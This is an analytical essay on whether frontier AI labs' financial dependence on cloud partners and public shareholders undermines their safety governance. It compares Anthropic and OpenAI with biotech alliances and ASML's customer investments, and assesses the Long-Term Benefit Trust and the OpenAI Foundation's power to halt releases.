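### What Anthropic tells its shareholders

Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance their profits against its public purpose. It also warns them that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that safety measures could slow its growth.

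Anthropic's directors can balance profit against the company's mission without putting the mission first. The law allows them to give up profit for safety, but it doesn't specify how much or when. Experts cited by Ortutay thought the company had wide leeway to decide whether it was benefiting society. Kreps said the real test would come when the public benefit became expensive.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain how directors' duties differ in a public benefit corporation. Twitter's directors received an offer far above what their advisers thought the company was worth, so refusing it would have breached their duty to shareholders, even if they thought Musk was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed the effect on the public as well. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors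 can defend a delayed release in court more easily than an ordinary company's directors could.

The prospectus should also make shareholders' complaints less persuasive. Those who bought after reading that safety might reduce their profits can hardly claim that a delay deceived them, though they can still sell their shares. There is little precedent, because few public benefit corporations are publicly traded, and those that are, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are much smaller than Anthropic.

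Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his view, the company wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as normal as possible. If he is right, the need to attract shareholders had already affected how Anthropic talks about risk, though not necessarily what it does about it.

### Does a stock-market listing change research?

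The best evidence on how a stock-market listing changes a company's research comes from other industries. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) compared American companies that completed a listing with companies that filed for one and then withdrew. Companies with poor prospects may be more likely to withdraw, which could bias a simple comparison, so Bernstein used movements in the Nasdaq index just after each company filed. A falling market leads some companies to cancel for reasons that have little to do with their research, which makes the comparison closer to an experiment.

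After companies went public, their own inventions became less important, measured by how often later patents cited them. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed became less productive. The companies also hired new inventors and bought more technology from outside.

A listed lab might likewise lose experienced safety researchers, or move them from long-term problems to work that helps the next product. But Bernstein measured patents, and much safety research is never patented. The companies in the study were also far smaller than Anthropic, and most did not have founders with a guaranteed majority of the ordinary vote. Such founders have less to fear from impatient shareholders, although they can't stop employees from selling their shares and leaving. By early December 2026, Anthropic had been public for just over two weeks, too short for any such effect to appear.

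## What happened to independence in biotechnology and chipmaking alliances?

Frontier labs have worked with large corporate partners for only a few years, but small biotechnology companies have relied on large drug companies since the 1970s. Economists can therefore study hundreds of their contracts and how the partnerships turned out. The small companies generally gave up more control when money was short, and were more likely to renegotiate if funding later became easier to find.

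### Why drug research is a useful comparison

A biotechnology company often starts with a promising discovery and little money. Testing a drug takes years, most candidates fail, and the company earns nothing from sales until a regulator approves one. A large drug company can pay for the trials and has the factories and sales staff the smaller company lacks. Frontier labs depend on their partners in much the same way.

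Biotechnology companies raised $6.2 billion from alliances with drug companies in 1998, three times as much as from private and public share sales combined, according to Nicholson, Danzon and McCullough (2005), in *Biotech-Pharmaceutical Alliances as a Signal of Asset and Firm Quality*. Their alliance contracts resemble the labs' contracts. Robinson and Stuart (2007), in *Financial contracting in biotech strategic alliances*, examined 125 agreements for early-stage research and found staged investment throughout. The drug companies received convertible equity and sometimes board seats, and their rights varied with the size of their stake. Some contracts linked the drug company's share purchases to a later stock-market listing, much as Google bought more Anthropic stock alongside its IPO.

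These alliances often helped the drugs succeed. Danzon, Nicholson and Pereira found that products developed in an alliance were more likely to pass the later, more complex clinical trials, particularly if the partner was large. Gary Pisano had earlier found the opposite and concluded that biotechnology companies were passing their weaker drugs on to partners. Nicholson and colleagues found no sign of this in their data.

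They did find that a biotechnology company signing its first deal received 47% less than one that had signed at least two before, after allowing for differences between the drugs. The discount fell to 28% on the second deal and disappeared by the third. Companies later recovered most of the first discount, because investors took a deal with a major drug company as a sign of quality and paid more for their shares. A poor first deal can therefore be a sensible choice, provided the company is free to make a better one afterwards.

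### Who should own an invention?

Aghion and Tirole's *The Management of Innovation* (1994) applied Hart's theory of incomplete contracts to research. Nobody can describe an invention precisely before it exists, so a research company and its customer cannot write a contract to deliver it. They can only agree in advance on who will own whatever the research produces. In the model, ownership should go to whichever side's effort matters more to success, because owners have more reason to work hard. But a research company that is short of cash or in a weak bargaining position may not get ownership even when it should.

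An example with invented figures shows why. A drug will be worth $1 billion if it works. If the research company owns it, the two sides will split the value evenly, and both will work hard enough to give the drug a 40% chance of success. Each side's expected share is then $200 million. If the customer owns the drug, the researchers have little reason to work hard and the chance falls to 25%, but the customer keeps all the value, so its expected share is $250 million.

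The two sides together are better off if the research company owns the drug, since the total is then $400 million instead of $250 million. The customer would want at least $50 million to give up ownership, and the research company would pay that to gain $200 million. If the research company doesn't have $50 million, the customer keeps the drug and the two sides together lose $150 million of expected value. The research company could raise the money by selling shares to someone else, but its founders would then own less of the company and have less reason to work for its success.

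*The ownership and financing of innovation in R&D races* (Fulghieri and Sevilir, 2001) added competition to the model. Two research companies, each with its own customer, race to make the same discovery. A research company and its customer are more likely to merge when the race is intense or the research company is short of money. If the race is intense but the research company is exceptionally productive, the customer may do better to fund it through an alliance and let it keep the invention. Cloud companies have treated OpenAI and Anthropic in roughly this way.

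In one model, each pair of partners chooses its form of organisation partly to commit itself to working faster than its rival. It would not choose that speed without a competitor. A partnership between a lab and a cloud company could speed up AI development for the same reason, even if neither partner pressed the other to hurry.

Both models compare arrangements by how well they serve the two companies, and leave out harm the invention might do to anyone else. An AI lab that owns its technology might build better AI models and make more money, but the theory is no reason to expect it to be more careful.

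### Poorer companies gave up more control

In *The Control of Technology Alliances*, Lerner and Merges (1998) tested Aghion and Tirole's theory on 200 biotechnology alliances signed between 1980 and 1995. They looked for 25 rights that a contract could give the company paying for the research, such as managing clinical trials, controlling patent lawsuits, delaying scientific publications or taking a board seat. One of the most common was the right to shelve a project. They then used regressions to see which research companies had given up the most rights.

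Companies with more money gave up fewer rights. In one version of the analysis, an extra $100 million of shareholders' equity was associated with giving up about 1.1 fewer of the 25 rights. The result held when Lerner and Merges accounted for the year of the deal, previous contracts between the companies and several other differences.

The effect was reliable but small. Total assets of $41 million, well above the average for biotechnology companies in the sample, corresponded to only about a third of one right. The company's finances, its patents and the state of the stock market together explained around 5% of the differences between contracts. Counting rights is also a crude measure, because it gives the power to delay a publication the same weight as control of manufacturing.

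Some results did not fit the theory. It predicts that research companies will keep more control of early projects, when success depends most on their own scientists, but if anything they kept less. A stronger patent position went with more rights for the partner when the research company was poor, and with fewer when it was rich. Lerner and Merges thought this raised doubts about whether the companies were choosing the arrangement with the highest joint value. A simpler explanation is that partners took as many rights as they could get, and wanted more from poor companies with strong patents.

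The Business of Biotechnology's *Biotech-Pharma Alliances*, an extract from a 2022 book, states that drug companies normally keep the "vast majority" of control rights. The regressions point to a lower figure, nine or ten of 25 rights in a typical alliance. But the 25 exclude rights that appeared in more than 95% of the contracts, so the drug companies' true share was probably higher.

Drug companies had a reason besides greed to want control, since researchers may spend a partner's money on their own projects and outsiders can find this hard to detect. *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements* (Lerner and Malmendier, 2008) examined 580 biotechnology agreements and found that funders more often had an option to end the deal when a contract could not specify the research. In the paper's model, a funder that ends the deal also gets broad rights to the technology. The threat of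 termination keeps researchers on the agreed project, and the cost of ending the deal discourages the funder from leaving just to seize their work.

### ALZA, ImmuLogic and Repligen

Lerner and Merges also describe three companies in detail. One of them, ALZA, developed new ways to deliver drugs to the body. In January 1978 it had little more than $1 million in the bank and was losing $2 million a month. It had nearly used up its bank credit and could not sell shares to the public. The Swiss drug company Ciba-Geigy rescued it and took almost complete control, with eight of the 11 board seats and 80% of the votes. Ciba-Geigy could also block ALZA's alliances with other companies and license any of its current or future products.

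Even this did not give Ciba-Geigy control of the research. ALZA's scientists went around Ciba-Geigy's middle managers or ignored their instructions, and the two companies quarrelled often. In November 1981, less than four years after the rescue, Ciba-Geigy agreed to end the alliance and sell its shares back to ALZA. Similarly, OpenAI's directors had the votes to dismiss Altman in 2023 but could not get the staff to accept it.

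ImmuLogic, which was developing allergy drugs, avoided ALZA's position by selling shares to the public before signing an alliance. In March 1991 its managers worried that a drug company would drag out negotiations until ImmuLogic was nearly out of cash and then demand concessions. So they listed the company on the stock market in May and signed an alliance with Marion Merrell Dow in December. ImmuLogic kept many of its rights, including an equal role in planning American marketing.

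In its 1992 alliance with Eli Lilly, Repligen accepted a lower royalty, 5% of the sales price, so that it could keep control of manufacturing the drug. It would also supply the drug to Lilly at about 15% of the sales price, which it believed was more than manufacturing would cost. Lilly extended the project in June 1995 but cancelled its involvement three months later because its priorities had changed, and Repligen's control of manufacturing gave it no power to keep Lilly interested.

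### What happened when funding was scarce

A company's finances are imperfect evidence of its bargaining power, because a badly run company may be short of money and also deserve less control. Lerner, Shane and Tsai (2003), in *Do equity financing cycles matter?*, partly avoided this problem by looking at the stock market instead. No small biotechnology company can make investors enthusiastic about the whole industry, so a weak market affects good and bad companies alike.

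A study of 200 biotechnology agreements from 1980 to 1995 found that those signed when it was hard to sell shares were more likely to give the larger partner most of the control, and were significantly less successful. Nicholson and colleagues, summarising an earlier version of the study, say these alliances were less likely to produce a drug that US regulators approved.

Weak markets may also have changed which companies formed alliances. Strong companies could perhaps wait for a better market while desperate ones, which may have had worse drugs, signed. *Do Equity Financing Cycles Matter?* (Lerner and Tsai, 2000), the earlier version of the paper, partly addresses this. It found poor results specifically among agreements that were signed in a weak market and gave the partner most of the control. That fits Aghion and Tirole's prediction that a shortage of cash can give ownership to the wrong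 party, but it doesn't rule out that the weakest companies also gave away the most control.

Companies were disproportionately likely to renegotiate these agreements if the market later improved. This is the most useful finding for AI labs because it suggests that a bad contract need not last. A research company that can raise money elsewhere has less need to accept its partner's terms. The partner may also prefer a smaller share of a successful project to full control of a failing one.

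### Why start-ups take money from companies that could copy them

A start-up can often raise money from a venture capital firm, which wants the start-up's shares to rise in value and has little use for its technology. A corporate investor may want the technology itself. In *Swimming with Sharks*, Katila, Rosenberger and Eisenhardt studied when start-ups take corporate money despite that risk, using a sample of 701 American technology companies and 4,077 funding rounds between 1979 and 2003. About one round in five included a corporate investor, and 55% of the start-ups had one at some point.

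The amount of money a start-up needed had the largest effect on whether a corporation invested in it. A round that was one standard deviation larger was 10% more likely to include a corporate investor. A greater need for manufacturing raised the probability by 4%, but a need for marketing made no clear difference, perhaps because start-ups could arrange marketing through an ordinary sales contract.

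Start-ups also chose corporate investors more often when they could protect themselves. The effect was 4% for waiting until a later funding round, when the product was more developed, and 2% for working in an industry where trade secrets were effective. Strong patents had no significant effect. One venture capitalist told the researchers a start-up must be independent enough before it takes corporate money, or it "becomes a development arm for the corporation."

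In interviews, corporate investors often said they preferred to stay off the board to avoid a conflict of duties, and some founders preferred this too. One founder wanted partners to be advisers or observers so that the directors could still hold closed meetings.

Katila and colleagues studied how these relationships began, so their results do not show how often investors later copied anything. They measured secrecy by industry, using a 1994 survey, so they could not tell how well each start-up kept its own secrets.

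OpenAI and Anthropic fit the first half of the pattern much better than the second. They needed more money than ordinary venture capital firms could easily provide, but they did not wait until they were strong to accept it from larger companies. OpenAI accepted Microsoft's investment in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, and Anthropic had a side letter with Google before it had released Claude. Secrecy did not protect them much, since their cloud partners could see much of their technology.

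### Roche and Genentech

Genentech, a Californian pioneer of genetically engineered drugs, remained partly independent for almost two decades after the Swiss drug company Roche bought 60% of it in 1990. Roche paid about $2.1 billion, of which nearly $500 million went into Genentech itself, and agreed to take only a minority of the board seats. Genentech kept its own managers, research programme and stock-market listing. Roche also received an option to buy the remaining shares at prices fixed in advance.

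The companies extended the option in 1995, and Roche gained rights to sell Genentech's products outside the United States. In June 1999 Roche used the option to become the sole owner. It could then have absorbed Genentech, but within weeks it began selling shares to the public again. Genentech's scientists were producing valuable cancer drugs, and Roche apparently thought they would do this better in a company with its own shares and culture.

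The new arrangement protected the other shareholders if Roche wanted full ownership again. Most of them would have to approve a merger, or Roche would have to pay a price based on valuations by two investment banks. In July 2008 Roche offered $89 a share for the 44% it did not own. A committee of independent directors rejected the offer but accepted $95 a share, or about $46.8 billion in total, after eight months of argument.

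The protections raised the price by about 7% but did not keep Genentech independent. They were meant to ensure that shareholders received a fair price, and Roche could pay one and still end Genentech's independence. Genentech had stayed independent for 19 years mainly because Roche found the arrangement profitable, and it lost that independence when Roche changed its mind. Even then, Roche kept Genentech's early research as a separate unit, so the scientists lost less autonomy than the board did.

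### Sanofi and Regeneron

Regeneron, a biotechnology company in New York State, put limits on its partner, the French drug company Sanofi, before Sanofi became a large shareholder. In November 2007 Sanofi agreed to pay for research into new antibody drugs. It also bought $312 million of new Regeneron shares, raising its stake from about 4% to about 19%.

The investment came with a standstill agreement, in which Sanofi promised not to buy more than a set share of Regeneron, eventually 30%. Sanofi also agreed to vote its shares either as Regeneron's board recommended or in the same proportions as other shareholders. It could vote freely on a few major matters, such as a change of control or a very large issue of new shares. From 2014, it could name one independent director once its stake reached 20%.

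The ceiling on Sanofi's shareholding stopped it from gradually buying control, and the voting rule stopped it from using a large minority stake to choose directors or block the board's plans. Regeneron's founders and other early shareholders also held a class of stock with ten votes a share, which made a hostile takeover even harder.

Sanofi and Regeneron let their antibody research agreement expire in 2017. In May 2020 Sanofi sold almost all of its Regeneron shares for about $11.7 billion, including $5 billion worth that Regeneron bought back. The two companies continued to sell drugs together, including Dupixent, a very successful treatment for eczema and asthma. Regeneron stayed independent throughout the 12 years that Sanofi was a major shareholder. Its success must have helped, because a company with popular drugs and plenty of cash rarely has to reopen an agreement that protects it.

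### Three rivals invest in ASML

The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print circuits onto silicon chips. In 2012 it invited its largest customers to help pay for developing machines for larger silicon wafers and machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print finer circuits. Intel agreed to buy 15% of the company, TSMC 5% and Samsung 3%. They paid about €3.9 billion for the shares and promised almost €1.4 billion more for research.

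A Dutch foundation held the shares on the customers' behalf. The customers could vote only in exceptional cases, such as a decision that would greatly change the company's nature. They also had to keep their shares for at least two and a half years and accept limits on buying more. ASML promised that every chipmaker could buy the resulting machines, whether or not it had invested.

ASML was in a much stronger position than ALZA or the young Genentech. It returned the money from the share sale to its other shareholders, so it wasn't short of cash. The investors were also competitors who all needed its machines. Neither Intel nor Samsung would have wanted the other to influence ASML's deliveries, so each had a reason to accept limits that also bound its rivals.

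The restrictions seem to have worked. ASML soon paused the project for larger wafers, and Samsung and TSMC used the ultraviolet machines for mass production years before Intel, which had bought the largest stake. Intel's own technical decisions also delayed it, so this doesn't prove that it tried to get better treatment and failed. TSMC sold its shares in 2015, Intel and Samsung sold theirs over the following years, and ASML remained independent.

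### How well the comparison fits AI labs

OpenAI's history with Microsoft resembles the renegotiations that Lerner and his colleagues found. OpenAI accepted Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider when it had little revenue and few alternatives. By 2026 it had many investors and several suppliers, and it had won much better terms. The link between outside money and better terms is unusually clear in Amazon's case, since Amazon reportedly agreed to pay its full $50 billion only after the last change to those terms.

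But one case that fits the pattern is weak evidence for it, and better funding was not the only thing that had changed. Competition authorities were examining the partnership, and Microsoft may have wanted to limit how much it spent on a single customer. OpenAI also made concessions to gain its freedom, including a promise to spend more on Azure, just as Repligen accepted a lower royalty to gain control of manufacturing.

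Anthropic's arrangements resemble ASML's more closely. Its non-voting stock serves much the same purpose as ASML's foundation, and its shareholders include several companies that compete with one another. Amazon would probably object if Google tried to direct Anthropic's choice of chips. But Amazon and Google both build models that compete with Claude, whereas ASML's investors did not make lithography machines. The two companies might disagree about which cloud Anthropic should use but both want it to be a weaker competitor.

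Intel, TSMC and Samsung could not make their most advanced chips without ASML's machines, so ASML had leverage over all of them. Anthropic, by contrast, buys from its investors, so dependence runs in the opposite direction. The biotechnology agreements with termination options let the funder leave an uncertain project, while Anthropic's largest cloud contracts mainly make it expensive for the lab to leave.

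Most drug alliances were also narrower than the labs' partnerships. A biotechnology company might give a partner the rights to one drug and keep the rest of its research, so a bad contract did not have to affect the rest of its work. Nearly all of a frontier lab's products depend on a few general-purpose models. Microsoft's licence from OpenAI is therefore closer to Ciba-Geigy's rights over everything ALZA invented than to an ordinary drug alliance. Elfenbein and Lerner's *Ownership and control rights in Internet portal alliances, 1995-1999* covers more than 100 alliances in a business that was changing almost as unpredictably as AI, but those contracts concerned websites rather than a technology on which both partners depended.

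The most important difference for safety is that a drug company can't sell a new medicine until a regulator has reviewed the evidence from its trials. If a partner persuades a biotechnology company to hurry or ignore a worrying result, the regulator may still catch the problem. US law has no such general requirement for AI models, so a lab's own decision is often the last check before release. A partner with the same influence could therefore do more harm at an AI lab than at a biotechnology company.

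The regulator's drug approvals also gave researchers a convenient measure of success. Lerner and his colleagues could show that alliances signed in a weak market did worse, but they did not study whether the partner's control made the drugs less safe. Researchers doing a similar study of AI labs could count model releases or revenue fairly easily, but they would have much more trouble finding an independent record of which models a lab should have delayed.

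## Does dependence on partners weaken governance designed for safety?

No US regulator has to approve a frontier AI model before its release, so OpenAI and Anthropic rely mostly on their own governance bodies to stop a dangerous one. Anthropic has its Long-Term BenefitRust, and OpenAI has the OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asked who can say no when a lab's commercial interests conflict with its mission. Partners have no known veto over these bodies, but they might still be able to make the bodies' powers useless.

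### The hollowing-out argument

The argument that dependence hollows out a lab's governance has five steps:

1. A safety body has the power to stop a decision, such as the release of a new model.
2. Stopping it would cost the lab's partners money.
3. The partners could respond by withholding money or computing power, or by offering jobs to the lab's staff.
4. The safety body expects them to do so.
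5. It therefore leaves its power unused.

OpenAI's safety committee has the power on paper to order a halt, while Anthropic's trust has it only indirectly. A halt would cost partners money, but the lab would still owe its minimum payments, which would limit suppliers' losses. Partners have more to lose as shareholders than as suppliers. If a halt pushed Anthropic's share price 10% below the offering price, Amazon would lose about $16 billion on its shares, before counting its notes.

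Partners have some ways to retaliate. SpaceX can end its contract on notice from early 2027, and Microsoft's job offer in 2023 helped OpenAI's staff put pressure on their board. But the largest cloud contracts bind the supplier as well as the lab, and a partner that damaged the lab would also damage its own investment.

The last two steps are mostly assumption. In 2023, OpenAI's directors fired Altman without consulting Microsoft, and then had to take him back. That is good evidence that a partner can help undo a decision, but not that fear of a partner stops a board from making one. Later boards may have learned to be more careful, though this is a guess.

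A safety body might leave a power unused because it trusts the lab's managers or hasn't yet seen a model it thought dangerous enough to stop, so its inaction isn't evidence of fear either.

### What Anthropic's trust can do

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company did not think being a public benefit corporation was enough, because the law lets directors consider the public's interests but does not make them accountable to the public. The trust is meant to provide that accountability by choosing most of the directors.

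The trust elects four of the seven directors, and shareholders elect the other three in a general vote. One of the trust's four choices needs additional approval, according to Zinner, so the trust may not be fully free to choose a majority of the board.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's prospectus denies the trust any authority over strategy or day-to-day management. But *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions under undisclosed terms. Both could be true if the trust blocks decisions through the directors it elects. The trust agreement would settle the question, but Anthropic had not published it when that article appeared in October.

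The trust also has a right to advance notice of certain major actions, which was part of its original design according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by loops, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as one example. The trust could therefore learn that a partner was about to receive a powerful model while its directors still had time to object.

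Anthropic expanded the trust's oversight powers in 2026. Under version 3.2 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, the trust can demand an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay published that June, notes that these powers concern models Anthropic has already built and give the trust no say over whether the company builds the next one.

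The trust's majority has been fragile. Directors chosen by the trust first became a majority in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned in May, and loops found his seat still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter at the time, Dario Amodei could break a tie as chief executive. During those months, a halt that Amodei opposed would have needed the support of at least one director the trust had not chosen.

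Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors. Before appointing anyone, they must tell the board's nominating committee, whose members include Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister. The trustees' independence from partners looks fairly secure, but they are closer to management. In August, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. But if trustees can expect senior jobs at the company, they have a reason to stay on good terms with the people they may need to overrule.

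### The founders' share and the way around the trust

Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which lets them elect the three directors the trust does not choose and decide most other shareholder votes. New stock cannot dilute its voting power. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes follow those of the other voting shareholders. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

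The founders' voting share protects Anthropic from its partners more than non-voting stock alone would. If Amazon sold its shares to a friendly buyer, the buyer would get votes but could not outvote the founders as long as the founders agreed with each other.

After the founders' share disappears, the trust will still elect most of the board. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, so a hostile investor would need several years to replace the directors whom shareholders elect. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point, but thinks it looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety.

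Accounts differ on what it takes to change the trust's powers. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that before the IPO, a change required the support of 85% of the voting stock, up from 75% before late 2024, plus three-quarters of the board. loops found no such override in the September 2026 charter and suspected that it was in the unpublished trust agreement. After reading the October prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Non-founder employees receive special shares with votes on a few matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described these shares as a planned tie-breaker on some corporate issues.

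An older criticism was that shareholders could remove an inconvenient trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay from the website AI Lab Watch, argued that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. If Mowshowitz is right, the criticism is still fair, but the founders and staff are now the people who can overrule the trust. Amazon and Google cannot overrule it with their shares, because Delaware law gives non-voting shareholders a vote mainly on changes that would harm their own class of stock.

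### What OpenAI's Foundation can do

The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged OpenAI's 2025 restructuring in court, because they oversee charities in the states where it is incorporated and based. They agreed not to oppose it after OpenAI accepted several conditions, which Delaware's attorney general described in a statement that October.

Under those terms, the Foundation appoints and can remove the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company. The Foundation's safety and security committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. When the company's directors decide safety and security questions, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings but is not one of its directors. OpenAI must also notify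 the attorneys general of significant changes to its governance.

On paper, this is considerably stronger than what Anthropic's trust has. OpenAI's directors are supposed to leave profit out of safety decisions entirely, while Anthropic's have to balance the two.

In practice the Foundation was not very separate from the company. When the terms took effect, almost all of its directors also sat on the company's board, and the conditions gave OpenAI a year to have at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, who did not. The Foundation also received about 26% of the company's shares, which pay for its charitable work. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, it therefore has a financial reason to hesitate over a halt that could hurt the share price.

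### Could either body order a six-month halt?

The table applies the same four questions to both labs.

| Question | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Could it order a six-month halt? | Not directly, but its directors could vote for one | Yes, for a release; its power over training is unclear |
| Who could stop the halt? | The founders and employees, by overruling the trust | The Foundation's own board, presumably by changing the committee; staff, by threatening to leave |
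| Who could punish it? | Google and Amazon, by holding back conditional financing; SpaceX, by giving notice | New investors, by refusing money; rival employers, by hiring staff |
| Has it used its power against a partner's interest? | No public case | No public case involving the committee; the nonprofit's board fired Altman in 2023 and then reversed itself |

At Anthropic, a halt would probably start with the board's safety and risk committee. Its members in October were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, both in seats that the trust fills. They would need to persuade at least two more directors. The board could dismiss managers who ignored it, but it would then need the staff's cooperation, which OpenAI's board did not have in 2023.

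OpenAI's committee can act more directly, but its power is narrower. It can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, but OpenAI might still use the model internally to develop the next one. It is also unclear whether a halt would bind Microsoft, whose licence covers OpenAI's models until 2032. If the licence lets Microsoft sell a model that the committee has stopped, the halt could fail even if nobody punishes OpenAI for it. Anthropic has granted no comparable licence in any public contract.

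Shareholders could sue over a halt, but a Delaware ruling suggests that they would struggle to win. Directors of a public benefit corporation generally meet their duty to balance its different interests if their decision is informed, disinterested and not so unreasonable that nobody of sound judgment would make it. In July 2026 a Delaware court applied this rule when it dismissed a suit by shareholders of MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation whose two largest lenders had gained control of it. Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026) describes the ruling as the court's first on how such directors must balance interests in a change of control.

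The ruling should reassure directors who want to delay a dangerous model, but it also protects those who give in to a financier. A board that released a model early because it feared losing a supplier could say it had weighed the risks to the public against the company's survival. If the directors had no personal stake in the decision, shareholders would find it hard to prove them wrong.

### Do partners matter more than founders and rivals?

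*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that money has made Anthropic's governance ineffective. The essay considers five possible checks on the company's next training run: its own safety policy, its customers, its compute partners, its public shareholders and the trust. It concludes that the first four are unreliable and that the trust's power to stop the run exists only on paper. It says the compute contracts are based on the assumption that nobody will ever use that power.

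The essay's main evidence is the history of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic published the first version in 2023, loosened it in October 2024 and dropped the commitment to pause in February 2026. SaferAI, an organisation that grades AI companies' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in 2024 and to 1.7 a year later. Anthropic's valuation kept rising over this period, from about $4 billion when it first published the policy to $380 billion in February 2026, when it raised $30 billion.

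This timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic's valuation rose so steadily that almost any policy change would have coincided with an increase. The low grades show that investors didn't punish Anthropic for weaker commitments, but they don't show that investors asked for them.

Anthropic says it has protected its leaders from investors. In its prospectus, it calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Reuters, in a story carried by KSL, also says the structure insulates the company from investor pressure. Partners hold non-voting stock, several suppliers compete for Anthropic's business, and the company has enough cash to survive a six-month delay.

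These protections counter the claim that one angry partner could force Anthropic to back down. They do less about the contracts, because Anthropic must pay its bills however its shareholders vote.

Mowshowitz puts more weight on the founders and the race between labs. He expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely, and notes that it told investors it would lose to its rivals if it didn't use AI to improve AI. On this view, a halt is unlikely mainly because the people in charge don't want to stop alone, which was also Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its commitment to pause. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that GovAI, a research organisation, largely agreed with that reasoning but warned that other companies had modelled their policies on Anthropic's and might follow it again.

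The essay replies that competition and investment are hard to separate. Anthropic could not have joined such an expensive race without outside money, and its investors paid a price that assumes rapid growth. This helps explain how Anthropic reached its present position, but it doesn't show that partners decide what Anthropic does now. A self-funded lab with the same founders and rivals would probably also refuse to pause alone.

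Anthropic could also reply to Mowshowitz that strong founders are useful because they can refuse a powerful customer or investor, as they did in the Pentagon dispute. But if the founders wanted to release a model that the trust's directors thought was dangerous, their share would help them overrule the trust, and they would need only the employees' support to do it.

Employees also connect the two explanations, because a partner with enough money can try to win over a lab's staff, as Microsoft did in 2023. Anthropic's employees now have votes as well as the ability to leave, and many own stock that would lose value in a long halt. But they may care more about safety than the average shareholder, so their power could either weaken or strengthen governance designed for safety.

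*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* listed three findings that would prove it wrong. The first was a public charter that kept the trust's majority and expressly reserved the authority to halt development. Anthropic kept the majority, but according to its prospectus, the trust has no authority over strategy. The second was a new safety policy with limits that outsiders could check. The third was that Anthropic, once it had public stock, would delay something important and tell its shareholders why. Anthropic's postponement of a training run comes close, but it happened before the listing, and there is no public sign that the trust ordered it.

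At Anthropic in late 2026, the founders and competition explain any weakening of safety governance better than partners do. The company's trust has little direct power for partners to weaken, and the company has enough cash to resist them. The argument that partners weaken governance fits OpenAI better, because its safety committee can halt a release and the company needs outside funding for years. But nobody has shown that the committee wanted to stop a model and held back because of a partner.

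### Contract terms that would help

Sharma thinks investors should test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. A lab could make that more likely by negotiating relief from its minimum compute payments during a safety halt, but no compute contract is known to include such a term.

Excusing a lab from some payments during a halt might cost its suppliers little. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft average about $34 billion a year. The other assumptions in this example are invented. Suppose that during a halt Anthropic handed back a third of the capacity those payments cover for six months, kept the rest for existing customers, and was excused from about $5.7 billion in payments. If the suppliers could resell 80% of the returned capacity, they would lose about $1.1 billion. If they put the chance of a halt at 5% a year, their expected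 loss would be about $57 million a year, or less than 0.2% of the payments. If every lab stopped at once and the suppliers could resell nothing, the expected loss would still be under 1%.

Suppliers would also object to a lab suspending payments during a safety halt. Some borrow to build data centres, and their lenders want reliable payments. A lab with weak sales might also present a commercial problem as a safety problem. An outside evaluator could confirm the reason for a halt, and the lab could lose access to the servers while it wasn't paying, which would also prevent it from using the pause to train its next model.

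A licence could require a partner to stop selling a model whenever the lab's safety body halts sales. Microsoft and OpenAI have agreed on "appropriate safety guardrails" for models built after AGI, and Anthropic requires human review before customers can use Fable on Bedrock. Neither arrangement is known to let a safety body halt a partner's sales. Microsoft would probably want something in return for accepting such a term, because a licence that a committee can suspend is worth less. But the term would close the most obvious gap in the OpenAI Foundation's powers.

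A lab could also limit how much of its computing comes from one supplier. Heim and colleagues raised the broader idea of limiting partnerships between labs and compute providers. PitchBook favored using several suppliers for a more commercial reason, and said in *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) that it would lower part of its rating of Anthropic if the prospectus lacked a credible plan for doing so after 2029. A strict limit could reduce a lab's discounts, add engineering work, and force it to turn down servers it needed during a shortage. No public contract contains such a limit. The ownership caps in Amazon's and Google's agreements restrict how much they can own, but not how much computing they supply.

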